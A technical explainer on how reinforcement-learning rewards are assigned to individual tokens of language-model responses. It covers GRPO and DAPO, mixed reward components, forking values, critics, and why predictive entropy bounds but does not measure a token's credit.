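# Token-level credit assignment in reinforcement learning for language models with mixed rewards

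## How a reward reaches the tokens of a response

A language model writes an answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the complete answer, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. The score usually covers the whole answer, but the algorithm adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, of which there may be thousands. Token-level credit assignment is the problem of finding a good rule for turning that score into a number for each token.

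Finding the tokens that earned a score is harder when the score has several parts. A coding assistant might earn points for working code and more points for readable code, and the tokens that made the code work may differ from those that made it readable. Many researchers use the model's uncertainty, or entropy, to find the tokens that mattered. They reason that a token can hardly have affected the score if the model was never going to write a different one.

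### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, researchers call the language model the *policy*. Given the prompt and the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next token, samples one and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it samples an end marker. The generated text is the *response*, which includes any reasoning before the final answer. A *verifier* then checks the response and returns a number, the reward. For a mathematics problem, the verifier can compare the final answer with a stored solution, and for code it can run tests. The reward is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

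The update comes next. Let $s_t$ stand for the prompt plus all tokens before position $t$, $y_t$ for the token that the policy sampled there, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy with parameters $\theta$, and $J$ for the expected reward. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, write the gradient that training follows as

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

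The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the sampled token more probable in that context. It is multiplied by the *advantage* $A_t$, which measures how much better the response or the token did than expected. A positive advantage makes the token more probable, a negative one makes it less probable, and a larger magnitude produces a larger change. The policy determines the direction for each sampled token, so a credit assignment rule can change only $A_t$.

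The formula uses an advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline that estimates the expected reward. If every reward were positive, using the plain reward would raise the probability of every sampled token, good or bad, and only the differences in how much each probability rose would carry information. Subtracting the baseline removes most of that noise. It leaves the average gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the token chosen. This follows from the policy gradient theorem, which *Trust the Critic More* (2026) restates for language models.

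### GRPO and DAPO

An older algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), gets its baseline from a second network that predicts the final reward from each prefix of the response. Because the prediction changes from one token to the next, PPO can give each token its own advantage. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives two reasons for dropping this network: it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when usually only the last token receives a score.

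GRPO compares responses with one another. The policy samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt, the verifier scores them all, and response $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose the policy answers a problem four times and one answer is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the sample standard deviation, which is 0.5 here. The correct response then gets (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = +1.5 and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.5 = −0.5. Some papers use the population standard deviation instead, which would scale all four values by the same factor, to +1.73 and −0.58.

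When all the responses in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This happens often. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) used the recorded solve rates of 215,608 mathematics problems to calculate that 44 percent of groups of eight responses would be all correct or all incorrect. They also proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, the GRPO update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the contrast between its correct and incorrect responses, so the multiplier is largest when the group is evenly split.

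GRPO also limits how fast the policy changes. A clipping rule caps the gain in the objective from moving a token's probability far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model. *DAPO* (2025) modifies GRPO by removing the drift penalty, raising the upper clipping limit so that improbable tokens can gain probability faster, and replacing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong. It also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group instead of averaging within each response first, and adds a penalty for overlong responses to the correctness reward.

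With these changes, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 50 points on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), compared with 30 with plain GRPO. DAPO has since become the usual baseline for work on token credit. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an influential study of high-entropy tokens, uses it. The name of one of DAPO's changes, "token-level policy gradient loss", is misleading because all tokens within a response still have the same advantage. The change is a new way of averaging the loss that gives long responses more influence than they had in GRPO.

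### One advantage for every token

GRPO computes one advantage for each response. *DeepSeekMath* copies that advantage to every token in the response, a practice known as *uniform credit*. *CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that this was still the normal practice in late 2026. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes its use in training a commercial coding model. On longer tasks, the model works over several generations, linked by summaries that it writes, and Cursor applies the final reward to every token in the chain, including the summaries.

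For example, a prompt might ask when a train arrives if it leaves at 14:40 and travels for 95 minutes. One response out of four gives the correct answer, 16:15. One of the others reads: "95 minutes is 1 hour 35 minutes. 14:40 plus 1 hour is 15:40. Adding 35 minutes gives 16:05." Only the last sum is wrong, but every token in that response gets −0.5, including the correct conversion of minutes into hours. Every token in the correct response gets +1.5, including the full stops and any mistake that the model made and then corrected.

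Uniform credit applies the same multiplier to every token, so most of the update concerns tokens that had no bearing on the outcome. Li and colleagues calculate that if $k$ of the $T$ tokens in a response decide the result, the signal at those tokens shrinks by a factor of $k/T$. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a response to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to 30,000 tokens and 20 to 100 reasoning steps. If each step depended on a single token, the deciding tokens would make up at most 1 percent of the response. The problem is smaller for the most predictable tokens, because the same multiplier can change the policy by different amounts. Where the policy already gave the sampled token a probability of 0.999, the gradient is tiny whatever the advantage.

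The other problem is that a good step in a failed response gets a penalty. The same step may also occur in successful responses, which can offset the penalty. Say that the successful response and two of the failures open with the correct conversion, word for word, and that the third failure opens with "95 minutes is 1 hour 25 minutes". The pushes on the correct conversion add up to 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +0.5 and the mistaken one gets −0.5, so both are in the right direction. Zhao and colleagues cite a result showing that where responses share a prefix, the group's advantages already act as a rough score for intermediate steps.

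However, the correction depends on repetition. Sampled responses soon diverge, and from then on each token has a context that no other response in the group shares, so nothing in that update offsets its −0.5. Over many updates the errors still tend to cancel, so the main drawback of uniform credit is noise. How much noise a training run can tolerate depends on the length of the text. Zhang considers uniform credit workable for single responses of a few thousand tokens but increasingly uninformative for software agents, which may produce more than 100,000 tokens before they receive a reward.

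### Rewards with several components

So far the verifier has returned a single score for correctness. Developers often want more from a model, so they add other *reward components*, each a separate score with its own verifier. A *mixed reward* is a training signal that combines two or more components, such as DAPO's correctness score and length penalty. Cursor combines more of them. It rewards solution quality, coding style and communication, and it penalises length and careless habits such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. Cursor's staff add components when they notice a problem, such as the model leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments. *Style* here means how a response is written (its tone, format, length and readability), as distinct from whether it does the task.

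According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the standard way to combine the reward components is to add them and apply GRPO to the sum. For example, a model might write four responses to a request for a short program. One verifier runs tests and returns 0 or 1, and another grades style from 0 to 1.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Sum | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
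| A | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | +1.11 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | +0.51 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.51 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.11 |

Response B fails its tests. On correctness alone, all its tokens would get −0.5, but its tidy style raises its total reward above the group's mean, so uniform credit makes the faulty line more probable along with the tidy ones. Response A works but is untidy, and its untidy tokens are also reinforced at +1.11. The same happens with penalties. Zhai and colleagues describe a model that calls an external tool with the correct arguments but omits a tag that the format requires. The penalty for the missing tag applies equally to the arguments, although the format verifier doesn't check them.

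Adding reward components also causes problems unrelated to tokens. For example, Cursor does not divide by the standard deviation, because doing so would greatly magnify small differences in behaviour when all responses in a group are equally correct.

### The levels of credit

Zhang's survey of 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 sorts methods by the size of the unit that gets its own credit. The smallest unit is a single token. A segment is a longer span that belongs together, such as the part of a solution that sets up an equation. A step is one move in an argument, such as one line of a derivation. *DeepSeekMath* already included a step-level variant of GRPO, in which a separate model scores every step and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step onwards. A turn is an agent's complete reply, usually ending in an action such as a search or a command,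 after which the agent sees the result. In multi-agent systems, credit can also go to each agent as a whole.

Coarser units are often the practical choice, and dividing a reward more finely is not an improvement in itself. *ProCredit* (2026) compared two ways of assigning the same progress reward to multi-turn agents. One assigned the whole reward to each turn as a unit, and the other spread it evenly across the turn's tokens. Whole-turn credit led on task completion by 8.3 points for a model with 4 billion parameters and by 3.6 points at 9 billion, and the two methods tied at 35 billion. The even split used no information about which tokens mattered, so the result is evidence against uninformed splitting but does not show how an informed split would perform.

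Credit must nevertheless be assigned to individual tokens, because the policy chooses tokens and the gradient contains one term for each of them. A method that assigns credit to steps or turns still has to give a value to every token within them, and copying a step's or turn's credit to all its tokens is uniform credit on a smaller scale. *How Much, Then Where* (2026) accordingly splits agent training into deciding how much credit an action deserves and deciding how to spread that credit over the action's tokens. Tokens are also the natural unit for mixed rewards, since a single missing tag can determine a format score. In addition, the policy's uncertainty at each token is available with almost no extra computation, as a by-product of generating the text.

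Measuring credit directly at the token level takes a lot of computation. One can estimate the value of a prefix by having the policy complete the response from there several times and counting the successes, but with eight completions at each of 1,000 positions, a single response would need 8,000 further generations. Zhao and colleagues report that in practice GRPO and its relatives have largely replaced both such methods and those that train a second network. An alternative that needs less computation is to multiply the shared advantage at each token by a *token weight*. Because this weight is never negative, it can shrink the penalty on a good step in a failed response but cannot turn the penalty into a reward.

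## What credit a token deserves

Ideally, each token's weight would reflect its effect on the outcome. Reinforcement learning normally defines that effect as the change in the policy's chance of success from just before the token to just after it.

### Value and credit

Suppose the verifier returns 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. Take the prefix $s_t$ before position $t$ and imagine that the policy completes it a very large number of times. The *value* of the prefix, $V(s_t)$, is the share of completions that are correct. The value of a possible next token $x$, written $Q(s_t,x)$, is the share that are correct when $x$ comes next. *Token credit* is the difference between the two for the token $y_t$ that the policy sampled:

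$$\delta_t = Q(s_t,y_t)-V(s_t).$$

Sampling a token only appends it to the prefix, so $Q(s_t,y_t)$ is the value of the next prefix. The token's credit is therefore the change in value from one prefix to the next. If the policy's chance of solving the train problem falls from 60 percent to 20 percent when it writes a token, that token's credit is −0.4.

$V(s_t)$ is the average of $Q(s_t,x)$ over the policy's possible next tokens, so credit at any position averages to zero over those tokens. A token gets positive credit only if it is better than the policy's average choice there. If the policy always writes the same token at some position, that token gets no credit, even if it is essential to the answer.

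Credit also depends on what the policy would do next. A wrong sum doesn't reduce the expected reward if the policy is certain to notice and correct it, but it removes nearly all of that reward if the policy never checks its work. The same token in the same text can therefore gain or lose credit as training changes the policy. Credit is harder to assign for agents because a transcript may omit things that affect success, such as the contents of a file. Zhang constructs a case in which transcripts, actions and rewards together are not enough to determine even whether an action helped or hurt.

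The credits in a response have a fixed sum. Each is the difference between two neighbouring values, so the intermediate values cancel, and the value of a finished response is its reward:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t = R - V(s_1).$$

If the policy solves a problem half the time, the credits in every correct response sum to +0.5 and those in every incorrect response sum to −0.5. GRPO's advantage, before it is divided by the standard deviation, estimates the same total, using the group's mean reward in place of $V(s_1)$. Uniform credit assigns that whole total to every token instead of dividing it among them.

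Uniform credit is noisy because it multiplies each token's gradient by $R-V(s_1)$, which equals that token's own credit plus the credits of all the other tokens. The other credits cancel on average, and Zhao and colleagues show that multiplying each token's gradient by its own credit gives the same expected update as multiplying it by the reward. In any single response, though, the other credits can easily be larger than the token's own.

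### How much credit there is to share

Credit describes the token that the policy happened to sample. To describe the position itself, Zhao and colleagues define the *forking value*, which is the variance of $Q$ over the policy's possible next tokens:

$$\nu_t=\sum_x \pi_\theta(x\mid s_t)\,\big(Q(s_t,x)-V(s_t)\big)^2.$$

It is zero where every likely token leads to the same chance of success. They prove that the forking values along a response add up, on average over the policy's responses to a prompt, to the variance of the reward:

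$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nu_t\Big]=V(s_1)\,\big(1-V(s_1)\big).$$

The proof squares both sides of the equation for the sum of credits and takes the average. The right side becomes $(R-V(s_1))^2$, which averages to $V(s_1)(1-V(s_1))$, the variance of a yes-or-no outcome. The left side expands into the squares of the individual credits and the products of credits at different positions. The products average to zero because a later credit averages to zero whatever the policy wrote earlier. The squares average to the forking values.

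Suppose a policy solves a problem half the time and makes three choices in each response. The first is between two equally likely methods, a good one that gives a 0.9 chance of success and a bad one that gives a 0.1 chance. The second is between two equally likely synonyms and doesn't affect the chance of success. The third determines whether the response succeeds. Ignoring the synonym, there are four possible combinations of method and outcome.

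| Method | Last choice | Probability | Credit of method | Credit of synonym | Credit of last choice | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Right | 0.45 | +0.4 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.5 |
| Good | Wrong | 0.05 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Bad | Right | 0.05 | −0.4 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Bad | Wrong | 0.45 | −0.4 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

The forking value of the first choice is 0.4² = 0.16, since both options lie 0.4 from the average. The choice between synonyms has a forking value of 0. The last choice is split 0.9 to 0.1 and decides the whole reward, so its forking value is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The total is 0.25, or 0.5 × 0.5, as the identity requires. The policy is evenly split on both the method and the synonym, but their forking values differ because forking value also depends on how much the options differ in expected reward.

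The identity limits how many positions can matter much. The total forking value is at most 0.25, when the policy solves the problem half the time, and it falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 10 or 90 percent. A position where an even choice raises or lowers the chance of success by 0.1 has a forking value of 0.01. Responses can therefore contain at most 25 such positions on average, whether they run to 500 tokens or 30,000, though a particular response may contain more. A response can also contain thousands of positions that each matter very slightly.

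The same argument works for any reward that depends only on the finished response, with that reward's variance on the right-hand side. A style score therefore has its own credits and forking values.

### Estimating credit directly

$V$ can't be observed, so it has to be estimated. The traditional tool is the second network in PPO, called a value network or critic. Its training data are poor because every prefix of a response has the same target, 1 if the response is correct and 0 if it is incorrect. The critic therefore needs many responses to learn where the chance of success changed within each one.

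*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) tested how well critics estimate the value of a partial response. It trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems and estimated the true value of each prefix from 256 fresh completions. By the usual measure of fit, the critics looked well trained. But given five possible next steps sampled from the same point, the 7-billion-parameter model's critic identified the best one little more often than chance for most of training. Its errors also grew towards the end of a response, where the text differed more from its training data.

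Newer critics have the same weakness. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the critic at least got the direction of change in value right between successive points in a response. The critic was right 50.3 percent of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9 percent at the last. In one response, the policy correctly derived sin² *x* = 0 and then claimed that *x* = 0 was the only solution. Measured by fresh completions, the claim lowered the chance of success by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

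Wang and colleagues rebuilt the critic around a consequence of Bayes' rule. The log-odds of success, $\log\frac{V}{1-V}$, change at each token by

$$\log\frac{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=1)}{P(y_t\mid s_t,R=0)},$$

which compares how probable the token is in responses that turn out correct and in those that turn out incorrect. In the example above, the good method appears in 90 percent of correct responses and 10 percent of incorrect ones. The ratio is 9, which moves the odds of success from 1:1 to 9:1. The new critic outputs one increment per token and adds them up. It got the direction right 52.7 percent of the time, compared with 50.7 percent for a standard critic with the same loss function. Policies trained with it scored 7.0 to 8.4 points higher on reasoning benchmarks than with ordinary PPO, a gain that seems too large for the slight improvement in direction to explain alone.

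*Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (Manvi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic other responses to the same prompt, along with their rewards. These help it infer what a correct answer looks like and how the policy tends to proceed. The critic's estimates became more accurate as the number of responses grew, and policies improved faster. The response being assessed must be left out, because otherwise the critic can copy that response's reward, which makes every advantage zero. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the critic writes out its reasoning before giving a value, and it ranks candidate actions more reliably as a result. *S3AC* (2026) includes two examples in which a critic's estimate rises at the right moments, such as when the policy matches its calculated 0.1622 to the multiple-choice option 0.1614. Critics can evidently learn some token credit,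 but two examples do not show how often they get it right.

Another option is to replace the critic with fresh completions sampled during training. Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled nine from the start of each reasoning step, and gave all tokens in a step the same credit to save computation. Each training iteration took up to twice as long as PPO for the larger model and up to five times as long for the smaller one, but the method reached PPO's best accuracy about 1.5 times faster overall for the larger model and 3 times faster for the smaller. Nine completions give a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.17 when the true value is 0.5, but the errors have no systematic direction and tend to cancel over many updates. Zhang points to another source of noise: feeding a text prefix back into a model does not restore the exact internal state it had while generating. Researchers can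 measure this noise by repeating nominally identical branches.

Completions from points along a sampled response are enough to estimate the credit of its tokens, but estimating forking values also requires completions from alternative tokens. Zhao and colleagues branch on several possible next tokens at a position and complete each branch many times. Sampling noise makes even identical branches differ in measured success rate, which inflates the variance between branches, so they use a formula that removes this excess on average. Their more detailed measurement, on a sample of positions in 800 responses, took 3.58 million completions and 2.97 billion tokens, or 6.2 hours on 16 GPUs. A single step of their training run uses 2,048 responses, so the method is useful for studying where credit lies but impractical for assigning it during training.

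The estimate that takes the least compute is OPPO, from Li and colleagues, which uses the log-odds formula without training a critic and needs one extra pass over the response. It replaces the formula's two unknown probabilities with ones a model can compute. The token's probability in correct responses is replaced by the probability the model assigns it when the prompt also contains the correct answer. Its probability in incorrect responses is replaced by the model's ordinary probability for the token.

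The second substitution can be very inaccurate. In the three-choice example, the good method ordinarily has a probability of 0.5, but only 0.1 in incorrect responses. Even if the first substitution were exact, the ratio would be 1.8 instead of 9, and the estimated chance of success after the good method would be 0.64 instead of 0.9. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation is worst near a value of 0.5, where a given piece of evidence changes the value most. They also found that the total of the estimated credits gets further from the required sum as responses get longer. Before training, they force each token's advantage to have the same sign as the response's, so they still cannot reward a good step in a failed response. But the method beat GRPO, DAPO and another baseline by up to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, so rough estimates of credit can be useful.

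### Tokens or reasoning steps

Some researchers think the token is the wrong unit for credit. He and Li (2026), in *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers*, argue that token credit depends on how a tokenizer splits text. A word such as "indivisible" can be split in more than one way, and "but" may be a different token with a capital letter or a space before it. Splitting a passage differently changes the number of credits and the size of each, but the total over a reasoning step stays the same because it depends only on the values at the step's beginning and end.

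Their other argument is that assessing single tokens takes far more completions than assessing steps. By their formula, about 740 completions from each of two prefixes are enough to tell whether a step that changes the chance of success by 0.1 helped or hurt, with at most a 5 percent risk of error. If 20 tokens share that effect equally, each changes the chance by 0.005, and the same confidence takes about 295,000 completions per prefix. The number of completions per prefix grows with the square of the number of tokens in a step. The total for a whole response grows with the cube, since there are also 20 times as many units to assess.

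This calculation assumes that credit is spread across the tokens of a step. He and Li concede that it may instead fall on a few decisive tokens, whose credit would be as easy to measure as the step's. Steps also depend on how one divides the text. He and Li told their models to put a numbered heading on each step to make the boundaries clear. A Qwen model did so in 99.6 percent of responses and a Gemma model in only 75.4 percent, so the remaining responses needed other rules. Step-level credit improved the scores of their own training method only slightly. Removing it lowered the average across eight benchmarks from 59.4 to 58.8, although the full method reached its best result in half as many training steps.

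The objection applies most strongly to methods that try to estimate the credit of each individual token. A token weight is easier to set, because it depends on an observable feature that many tokens share and only has to be right for those tokens on average. In the three-choice example, the choice of method has an average credit of 0.32 among correct responses, because nine in ten of them used the good method (+0.4) and one in ten the bad one (−0.4). The synonym averages 0 and the last choice 0.18. Among incorrect responses, the averages are −0.32, 0 and −0.18. Weights in the ratio 0.32 to 0 to 0.18 therefore suit both groups, and the forking values, 0.16, 0 and 0.09, are in the same ratio.

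Zhao and colleagues prove a more general version. They look for the non-negative weight, based on a given feature, that minimizes the mean squared error between the weighted advantage and the true credit. The feature they use is a token's uncertainty rank within its response. Under an assumption about what can be inferred from that rank, the best weight is the average of the forking values after each is divided by the chance of success at that point, $V(s_t)$, in correct responses and by $1-V(s_t)$ in incorrect ones.

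Averages are also much easier to estimate than individual credits. When He and Li assessed 30,000 reasoning steps with 128 completions per prefix, the error on a single step could be as large as 0.06. The average effects they found were smaller, +0.032 in correct responses and −0.021 in incorrect ones, but most of the error cancels when averaged over thousands of steps. The tokenizer also matters less, because a policy keeps the same one throughout training and the update needs a multiplier for each token the policy samples, however arbitrarily the text is split.

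Weights that are right on average can still be wrong for individual responses. In the third row of the table, a correct response began with the bad method, and any positive weight on that choice makes the bad method more likely. Zhao and colleagues' proof also covers only the multipliers. Reducing their error lowers an upper limit on the error in the update, but the weighted update can still be biased. If the feature does not separate tokens with high forking values from the rest, the best weight is nearly the same for every token, so credit is close to uniform.

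## Predictive entropy and the credit a token can carry

The feature that researchers most often use to set token weights is *predictive entropy*, the uncertainty of the policy's next-token distribution at one position. It is

$$H_t=-\sum_x \pi_\theta(x\mid s_t)\,\ln \pi_\theta(x\mid s_t),$$

where the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Entropy is zero when the policy is certain of the next token and $\ln n$ when $n$ tokens are equally likely.

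In the three-choice example, the policy picks between two equally likely methods, so the entropy of that choice is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The choice between two equally likely synonyms has the same entropy. The last choice has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so its entropy is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1$, or 0.33 nats.

Entropy therefore ranks the synonym equal to the method and above the last choice, although the synonym doesn't affect the outcome. Zhao and colleagues give a simpler example, in which a policy writes two tokens, each with the equivalent of a fair coin toss, and the reward depends only on the second. Both positions have an entropy of 0.69, but their forking values are 0 and 0.25. The two next-token distributions are identical, so any formula that uses only those probabilities gives both positions the same value.

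### Fork probability and fork consequence

To separate what the probabilities reveal from what they don't, Zhao and colleagues split the forking value into two factors. The *fork probability* is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ:

$$C_t=1-\sum_x \pi_\theta(x\mid s_t)^2.$$

The sum is the chance that both draws produce the same token. The *fork consequence*, $\kappa_t$, measures how much a difference between the draws affects the chance of success. It is half the average squared gap in that chance when the two draws differ. The forking value is $\nu_t=C_t\,\kappa_t$.

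The proof uses the fact that a variance equals half the average squared difference between two independent draws. The forking value is a variance, so we can calculate it by drawing two tokens independently and comparing their chances of success. Only pairs of different tokens contribute, and they occur with probability $C_t$.

| Choice | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Fork probability | Fork consequence | Forking value |
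|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Synonym | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Last choice | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

The two methods differ by 0.8 in their chance of success, so the fork consequence is 0.8²/2 = 0.32. At the last choice, the gap is 1 and the consequence is 0.5, the largest possible. The choice of method still has the higher forking value because two draws differ nearly three times as often there as at the last choice.

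A training run can compute the fork probability of every token from probabilities it already has. The other factor, the fork consequence, is why the forking value takes so much compute to measure. Entropy-based methods in effect use the fork probability and rely on a guess about the fork consequence.

The fork probability also appears in the ordinary update. A policy turns a raw score for each token, called a logit, into a probability. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an update changes the sampled token's logit in proportion to its advantage times one minus its probability. The average of one minus the probability, over the tokens the policy might sample, is the fork probability $C_t$. For a given advantage, the average change in the sampled token's logit is therefore proportional to 0.50 at the method and the synonym and 0.18 at the last choice.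 Uniform credit already changes this logit more, on average, at uncertain positions, and a weight that grows with entropy increases the difference.

### Why low entropy limits the forking value

Although entropy can't measure the forking value, it does limit it. Zhao and colleagues prove that

$$\nu_t\;\le\;\tfrac{1}{2}C_t\;\le\;C_t\;\le\;H_t.$$

The first inequality holds because chances of success lie between 0 and 1. The squared gap between two of them is at most 1, so the fork consequence is at most one half. The last choice in the example reaches this limit, since one option guarantees success and the other guarantees failure.

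Entropy $H_t$ is at least the fork probability $C_t$. Entropy is the average of $-\ln \pi_\theta(x\mid s_t)$ over tokens drawn from the policy. Because $-\ln$ curves upwards, its average over several numbers is at least its value at their average, by Jensen's inequality. The average probability of a drawn token is $\sum_x \pi_\theta(x\mid s_t)^2$, which equals $1-C_t$, so $H_t\ge-\ln(1-C_t)$. This bound is at least $C_t$, because $-\ln(1-c)\ge c$ for every $c$ from 0 up to 1. At the last choice, $H_t$ is 0.33, $-\ln(1-C_t)$ is 0.20 and $C_t$ is 0.18.

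The forking value is therefore at most half the entropy. A position with an entropy of 0.01 nats has a forking value of at most 0.005, whatever the alternative tokens would have led to. The same proof shows that the forking value is at most one minus the probability of the most likely token. If that token has a probability of 99.9 percent, the forking value is at most 0.001.

The limit soon becomes useless as the policy's uncertainty grows. The chance of success has a variance of at most $V(s_t)(1-V(s_t))$, which never exceeds 0.25, and an even choice between two tokens already allows that much. A position where the policy is uncertain among fifty tokens can therefore carry no more credit than one where it is uncertain between two, and it may carry less. For example, if the policy has a 98 percent chance of success from some prefix, the next token's forking value is at most 0.02, however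 uncertain the policy is about that token.

The proof depends only on the range of the reward, so it also applies to a style score between 0 and 1. Suppose a style grader gave 1 to responses with one of the two synonyms and 0 to responses with the other. The choice of synonym would have a forking value of 0.25 for style and 0 for correctness. Its entropy would be 0.69 nats whichever reward is considered, so entropy alone can't show which reward component a token affects.

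### The information-theoretic bound

He et al. derive a separate limit by asking what can be inferred about an earlier token from the outcome. Suppose someone knows the text before that token and whether the response succeeded, but can't see the token itself. In the three-choice example, they would raise their probability that the policy chose the good method from 0.5 to 0.9 after a success, or lower it to 0.1 after a failure.

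He and colleagues treat the ratio between this hindsight probability and the ordinary one as the ideal measure of credit. A ratio above 1 means that the token is more common among responses with that outcome. By Bayes' rule, the ratio after a success is $Q(s_t,x)/V(s_t)$, which for the good method is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The average logarithm of the ratio, over outcomes and over the tokens that lead to them, is the *conditional mutual information* between the token and the outcome. It equals the amount by which learning the outcome reduces uncertainty about the token:

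$$I_t = H_t - H(y_t\mid s_t,R)\;\le\;H_t.$$

The subtracted term is the uncertainty that remains once the outcome is known. It can't be negative, so the information can't exceed the entropy.

The outcome reduces the uncertainty about the choice of method from 0.69 nats to 0.33, a difference of 0.37 before rounding. It provides 0 nats of information about the choice of synonym. At the last choice, the earlier text and the outcome together determine the token, so the information equals the token's full entropy of 0.33 nats.

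These values add up to 0.69 nats, the entropy of an outcome that is equally likely to be success or failure. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) proved that, in general, the information at successive steps sums to the information between the whole sequence of steps and its return. For a right-or-wrong reward, that total is at most 0.69 nats.

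This total is tiny compared with the entropy of a long response. A response of 1,000 tokens with an average entropy of 0.3 nats per token has 300 nats in total. At most 0.69 of them, or 0.23 percent, can carry information about whether the answer is correct. The rest must concern other things, such as wording or the order of steps. A typical uncertain token therefore has far less credit than its entropy allows.

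The two bounds are related by Pinsker's inequality, which implies that the information at a position is at least twice its forking value. The information-theoretic bound therefore also implies that the forking value is at most half the entropy, but the bound derived from fork probability is tighter.

Information and forking value can still rank positions differently, especially on hard problems. Suppose the chance of success is 2 percent, and an even choice either doubles it or reduces it to zero. The forking value is 0.0004 and the information is 0.014 nats. If an even choice instead moves a 50 percent chance up or down by 10 points, the forking value is 0.01, which is 25 times as large, but the information is 0.020 nats, only about 1.4 times as large. Forking value is the better guide to the immediate gain in expected reward, because that gain depends on differences in the chance of success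 rather than differences in its logarithm.

### Rare tokens, signs and untried alternatives

Both bounds apply to averages over the tokens that the policy might write. For example, a policy might always solve a problem unless it miscopies a digit, which it does once in 1,000 attempts. The position where it copies the digit has an entropy of 0.008 nats and a forking value of 0.001. But when the policy miscopies the digit, that token has a credit of −0.999 because it alone causes the failure. He et al. note that their bound limits the expected shift in probability, not the shift for every sampled token. A low-entropy position therefore rarely matters much, but it can still decide whether a particular response succeeds.

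Entropy also doesn't determine the sign of a token's credit. It depends on the policy and the preceding text, so it is the same whichever token the policy then samples. At the choice of method, entropy is 0.69 nats whether the policy picks the good method, which has a credit of +0.4, or the bad one, which has a credit of −0.4. The sign has to come from the reward, in practice through the advantage of the whole response.

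He and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens were more common in failed responses than in successful ones, while the distributions of low-entropy tokens were nearly identical. This finding is about positions, not the tokens chosen there. A policy may be less certain on problems it can't solve, or after it has already made a mistake.

The bounds also apply only to the policy that produced the responses. An alternative that the policy almost never chooses adds almost nothing to the forking value, even if it would completely change the outcome. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure*, provide evidence that such alternatives exist. They took failed responses to competition mathematics problems, found 32-token stretches where the policy had low entropy, and sampled 64 new continuations from the start of each stretch. They then repeated the sampling after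 inserting a short cue, such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step."

The cue raised the share of correct continuations from 15.9 to 25.8 percent for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 10.5 to 17.4 percent for Qwen3-8B-Base. Many of these failures were therefore avoidable, but the policy was unlikely to avoid them without the cue. Reweighting tokens can't reinforce a correction that never appears in a sampled response. It can only make the usual continuation less probable, which raises the combined probability of the alternatives.

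### Entropy and surprisal

Some methods use *surprisal* instead of entropy. Surprisal is the negative log probability of the sampled token, $-\ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$, and entropy is the average surprisal over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. At the last choice in the example, the likely token has a surprisal of 0.11 nats and the unlikely one 2.30, so the entropy is 0.33. A token chosen from ten equally likely options also has a surprisal of 2.30, but there the entropy is 2.30 as well. High surprisal can mean either that the policy was uncertain or that it was confident but sampled an unlikely token.

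In principle, surprisal provides useful information that entropy doesn't. Credits at a position, weighted by token probability, average to zero, so when there are only two options, the rarer one always has the larger credit in magnitude. At the last choice, the magnitudes are 0.1 for the likely token and 0.9 for the unlikely one. Surprisal would also identify the miscopied digit, at 6.9 nats. But a real vocabulary contains many harmless rare tokens, and an unusual phrasing can have the same surprisal as an error that makes the answer wrong.

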